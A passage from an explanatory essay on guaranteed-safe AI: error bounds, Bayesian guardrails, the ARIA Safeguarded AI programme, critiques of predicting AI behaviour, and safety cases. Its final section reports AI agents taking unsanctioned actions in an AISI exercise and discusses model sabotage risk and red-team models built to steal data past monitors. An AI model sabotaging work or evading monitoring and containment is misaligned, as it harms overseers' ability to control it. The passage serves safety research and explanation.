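The guarantee also fails if the person runs, or if she steps out from behind a door where the sensors can't see her. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple way to include such errors. If the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, then a system that meets its specification for *n* steps according to the model will meet it in reality with a probability of at least

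(1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>

The hazard-rate formula applies here too. If each step is a year, a 99% guarantee over 300 years needs a model with less than about a 0.003% chance of being wrong each year. That figure comes from what people know about the world, so the proof can't supply it.

Dalrymple and colleagues consider the objection that chaos makes an accurate enough world model impossible. They reply that a model can include its own uncertainty, which would weaken the guarantee by the right amount. They also argue that if an AI system can predict the world well enough to carry out a complicated and dangerous plan, people should be able to build a model accurate enough to prevent it. But an attacker needs only one plan that works, and can correct it along the way, while the model has to cover every plan that could do harm. They also say that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about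 the world, and that theirs makes them explicit. That is true, but some approaches rely on far fewer assumptions than others. For example, a switch that cuts off a machine's power relies on far fewer than a proof that the machine's medical advice will never hurt anyone.

### When nobody knows which model is right

The cart's designers could measure how fast people walk, but for many dangers, several theories fit the evidence. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues (2024) worked out how to limit the probability of harm in that situation. Their method gives each theory a probability, updates the probabilities as evidence arrives, and finds the most worrying theory that is still plausible. A guardrail would run this check before each action and block the action if a plausible theory predicts too much danger.

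Suppose an AI system plans to release a new microbe to clean up polluted soil. Under theory A, the microbe is harmless. Under theory B, it has a 50% chance of ruining the soil. On the evidence so far, theory A has a 99.8% probability and theory B has a 0.2% probability. Averaged over the two theories, the chance of harm is 0.2% × 50% = 0.1%, so a guardrail that allowed average risks of up to 1% would approve the release.

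The cautious guardrail checks whether the evidence has ruled out B. If B is true, its probability can still fall through bad luck, but there is at most a 1% chance that it will ever fall below a hundredth of its starting value. For the same reason, a gambler who bets at fair odds has at most a 1% chance of ever multiplying her stake by 100. If B started at 10%, the guardrail should treat B as plausible until its probability falls below 0.1%. At 0.2%, the guardrail therefore still treats the chance of harm as 50% and blocks the release until more evidence comes in. The 1% limit on the chance of wrongly dismissing a true theory covers all future checks together, which is valuable for a system that has to run for years.

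The result depends on the true theory being on the list with a reasonable starting probability. If every theory on the list had left out twisting, the result wouldn't have saved the Tacoma Narrows Bridge. Exact probabilities are also impossible to calculate for realistic numbers of theories. Dalrymple and colleagues describe ways to approximate them with neural networks or repeated sampling, and the approximations improve with more computing. But a system whose probabilities are slightly wrong loses the exact guarantee, and one that guards against every plausible danger may block nearly everything. Bengio and colleagues present their work as theory and leave both problems open. Bengio has since founded a nonprofit, LawZero, which aims to build an AI system that could act as such a guardrail.

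### Objections about the physical world and the specification

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) accepted that proofs can give strong guarantees about programs, but argued that for the physical world they can cover only rough approximations over short periods. Proving that a DNA sequence could never harm anyone, for example, would require a far more detailed model of the human body than scientists have, along with measurements of real bodies that nobody could collect. He also pointed out that a proof about a machine's design helps only if the real machine matches the design, which people have to check by inspecting the machine.

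Dalrymple and colleagues had already conceded much of this. They wrote that even a perfect model of physics wouldn't show whether a molecule is toxic to people, because the answer depends on facts about human cells that physics alone doesn't determine. They suggest starting with easier tasks, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain known pathogens, or AI chips that provably stop working after a set date. These proofs avoid Dickson's first objection by replacing "harmless" with something a machine can check. His second objection still applies, because someone could tamper with the synthesiser. Dalrymple and colleagues propose sensors that detect tampering and erase the machine's secret keys, but the sensors would also need guarantees.

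Replacing "harmless" with something easier to check creates another risk. The hospital cart could meet its specification and still block a fire exit, or stop so suddenly that somebody trips over it. A simple cart would rarely do either, but a very capable system working hard to save time might find many such loopholes. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure can stop working once it becomes a target, even if it works well under ordinary conditions.

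Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that such gaps are unavoidable in general-purpose AI. Developers can't express exactly what they want in mathematics, and training never produces a model that fully satisfies even the objective they did express, because the model's capacity and data are limited and training stops short of the best solution. Pushing a system harder towards a slightly wrong objective may at first give people more of what they want and later less. Maier and colleagues say nobody can locate the turning point in advance, so developers need to limit how far they optimise such systems.

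A verifier would help with half of this problem. It checks the finished system, so errors in training don't matter if the system passes. But it checks only against the specification, so it can't detect that the specification leaves out fire exits. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend specifications that a system can satisfy completely, because that removes the pressure to keep optimizing. A cart that must stay six metres from everyone doesn't satisfy the specification any better by staying ten metres away. This doesn't help if the specification leaves out a serious harm, so someone still has to foresee what belongs in it.

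### Where the Safeguarded AI programme stands

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has run a programme funding tools for guaranteed safe AI since mid-2024. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* gives its budget as £59m. Dalrymple directed the programme at first. The original plan was to show that AI could manage parts of the economy under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would lead to agreement that powerful AI should act only through a verified gatekeeper.

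The programme has changed a great deal since then. ARIA (2025) explained in November that it had stopped a competition to develop specialised AI systems because its directors expected ordinary AI progress to supply most of the same abilities soon. They would therefore probably have chosen none of the applicants. The £18m for that work went to general tools for modelling and proof. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient.

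ARIA has also cancelled a second round of projects on physical systems and is instead spending £22m on eight cybersecurity projects. These will test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. A few earlier projects on physical systems are continuing. In one, a team interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

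Cybersecurity is a sensible place to start. In a programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, seL4 and other verified components withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real vehicles, including a crewed helicopter. The difficulty was the labour involved, since the original seL4 proof took about 20 person-years. AI could greatly reduce that labour, and nobody would have to trust the AI, because a small, simple program can check a finished proof.

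Ammann also describes specifications that limit the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. That is close to the standard Dakara proposed, and it would require predicting two futures, one in which the agent acts and one in which it does nothing.

ARIA says it changed direction because AI was advancing so quickly, not because of objections like Dickson's. But the new direction avoids his objections for now, because a program's world consists mostly of its inputs and its hardware, which engineers can describe almost exactly. If all eight projects succeed, they will show that AI can produce proofs about software at low cost, but not that anyone can model people or ecosystems well enough to prove that an AI system won't harm them. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) says that sound models of physical laws are still challenging to construct.

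### The prediction problem

Other critics doubt that people could predict the AI system itself. In an essay for an Open Philanthropy contest, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that solving alignment requires first solving the *prediction problem*, their term for predicting whether an AI system's actions will lead to outcomes in some target set, such as those in which humanity survives.

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider the reply that people need to know only a system's goals, just as someone can predict that a chess engine will win without predicting its moves. If "goals" means what the system tends to do, then knowing its goals already means predicting what it will do. If a system learns its goals in training, nobody can be sure what it has learned. For example, a robot that learned to find a red square in a maze might start painting the floor red once it had paint. Writing the goals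 in directly would solve the problem, but nobody builds general-purpose systems that way. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are right that finding out a system's goals is itself a kind of prediction, but that doesn't make it as hard as predicting each action.

They also argue that no one can be certain that a very intelligent system is safe. An agent can't know for certain what it will decide until it has weighed the reasons. But a method for predicting whether the agent is safe would have to be simpler than the agent, so the agent could apply the method to itself and learn its decision early. Since it can't know its decision early, they conclude that no such method exists.

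The hospital cart is a counterexample. The proof that it will stop in time covers every decision its navigation software could make. If the software read the proof, it would learn that the cart won't be moving when it touches anyone, but not which way it will turn the cart. The argument therefore applies only when safety depends on what the agent decides and nothing outside the agent limits the result. That may well be the usual case for a superintelligence, because it might find a way around any limit people build.

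Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that their argument doesn't rule out probabilistic predictions, since people often predict their own choices with fair confidence. They want any such prediction to come with a provable margin of error, and they know of no method that provides one for systems likely to be generally intelligent. The demand is reasonable, and Bengio and colleagues are working towards meeting it.

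They also doubt that anyone could control a system more intelligent than themselves, citing a 1970 theorem by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby that every good regulator of a system must be a model of it. They infer that a controller would need to be about as complex as the AI, and therefore about as dangerous. But the theorem allows the model to be very crude. A thermostat with two settings can regulate a house with countless possible states, because it only has to distinguish between states that require different responses.

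Kuhn restated the argument in *Taming the Fire of Intelligence*. Some readers replied that most researchers had long ago given up hope of proving a superintelligence safe. Another objected that calling such systems "inherently unsafe" means little without a definition of safety. Kuhn answered that when people don't know a system's goals, they should err on the side of caution. He compared AI to fire, which people made safe by learning where they could use it for limited tasks without burning the house down. Guarantees for limited tasks, such as the cart's, fit this advice.

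*Unpredictability and the Increasing Difficulty of AI Alignment for Increasingly Intelligent AI* also claims that people must predict a system's goals or actions more precisely as it becomes more capable. The cart example supports a version of this. If the cart's speed doubles to 3 metres per second, it takes 3.5 seconds and 6 metres to stop, and a person can cover 7 metres in that time, so the clearance it needs rises from about 6 metres to 13. To use the faster cart in the same corridors, the hospital would have to predict people's movements much better or fit stronger brakes.

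Minai (2025), in *Bounded Alignment*, thinks people should stop expecting certainty from AI with general intelligence, because nobody can anticipate every situation it will meet. He proposes that its behaviour should almost always be acceptable to almost everyone it affects, which is roughly what people expect of well-behaved humans and trained animals. But a system that makes 1,000 decisions a day and gets 99.99% of them right makes a bad one about every ten days. Whether that is tolerable depends on how much harm the worst decision could do. The operators of a superintelligence would need a numerical estimate of how often it will make bad decisions, which a dog's owner can do without because a badly behaved dog can do only limited damage.

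### What developers claim about their models

A *safety case* is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and railways have long had to write them. AI developers make similar arguments in risk reports and in system cards, the documents they publish with new models. These arguments usually end with a judgement that the risk is low, rather than a numerical limit on it.

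In early 2026, for example, Anthropic published a report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage people's work or their control over AI. Anthropic judged the risk that such sabotage would lead to catastrophe as very low but not negligible. It argued that tests had found no sign of consistent, dangerous hidden goals and that monitoring and other safeguards would make serious sabotage difficult.

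A judgement that the risk is "very low" may be correct, and an invented number would be no better. But "very low" could mean a 1% chance of catastrophe for each model or a 0.01% chance. If companies released 20 such models with independent risks, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 18% in the first case and 0.2% in the second. Without a number, nobody can add up the risks or compare them with the limits that society sets for dams and aircraft.

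Safety arguments that rely on monitoring also depend on how quickly it detects problems. In AISI's exercise, the unsanctioned actions occurred between 25 and 28 July. The institute had no dedicated live monitoring of the agents, and its general security systems raised the alarm only on the last day. AISI then stopped every run within an hour. It is now adding live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access, and it says that containment should hold even if a model tests its boundaries.

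*A Sketch of an AI Control Safety Case* (Korbak et al., 2025) outlines how a developer could get closer to a numerical estimate of risk. A *red team*, whose job is to attack the defences, builds a version of the model that tries to steal data, and the developer counts how often it succeeds. If it got past the monitors in 2 of 1,000 independent attempts, the 95% upper confidence limit on its success rate would be about 0.6% per attempt. The developer could then estimate the risk for a given number of attempts, provided the real model attacked no more skilfully than the red team's version and the monitors worked as well in real use as in the test.

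The first of these conditions would be the hardest to meet if the system were a superintelligence. Human red teams could not attack as well as it could, so their failures would be little evidence that it would fail too. Developers could use a second superintelligence as the attacker, but they would then have to contain that one too.
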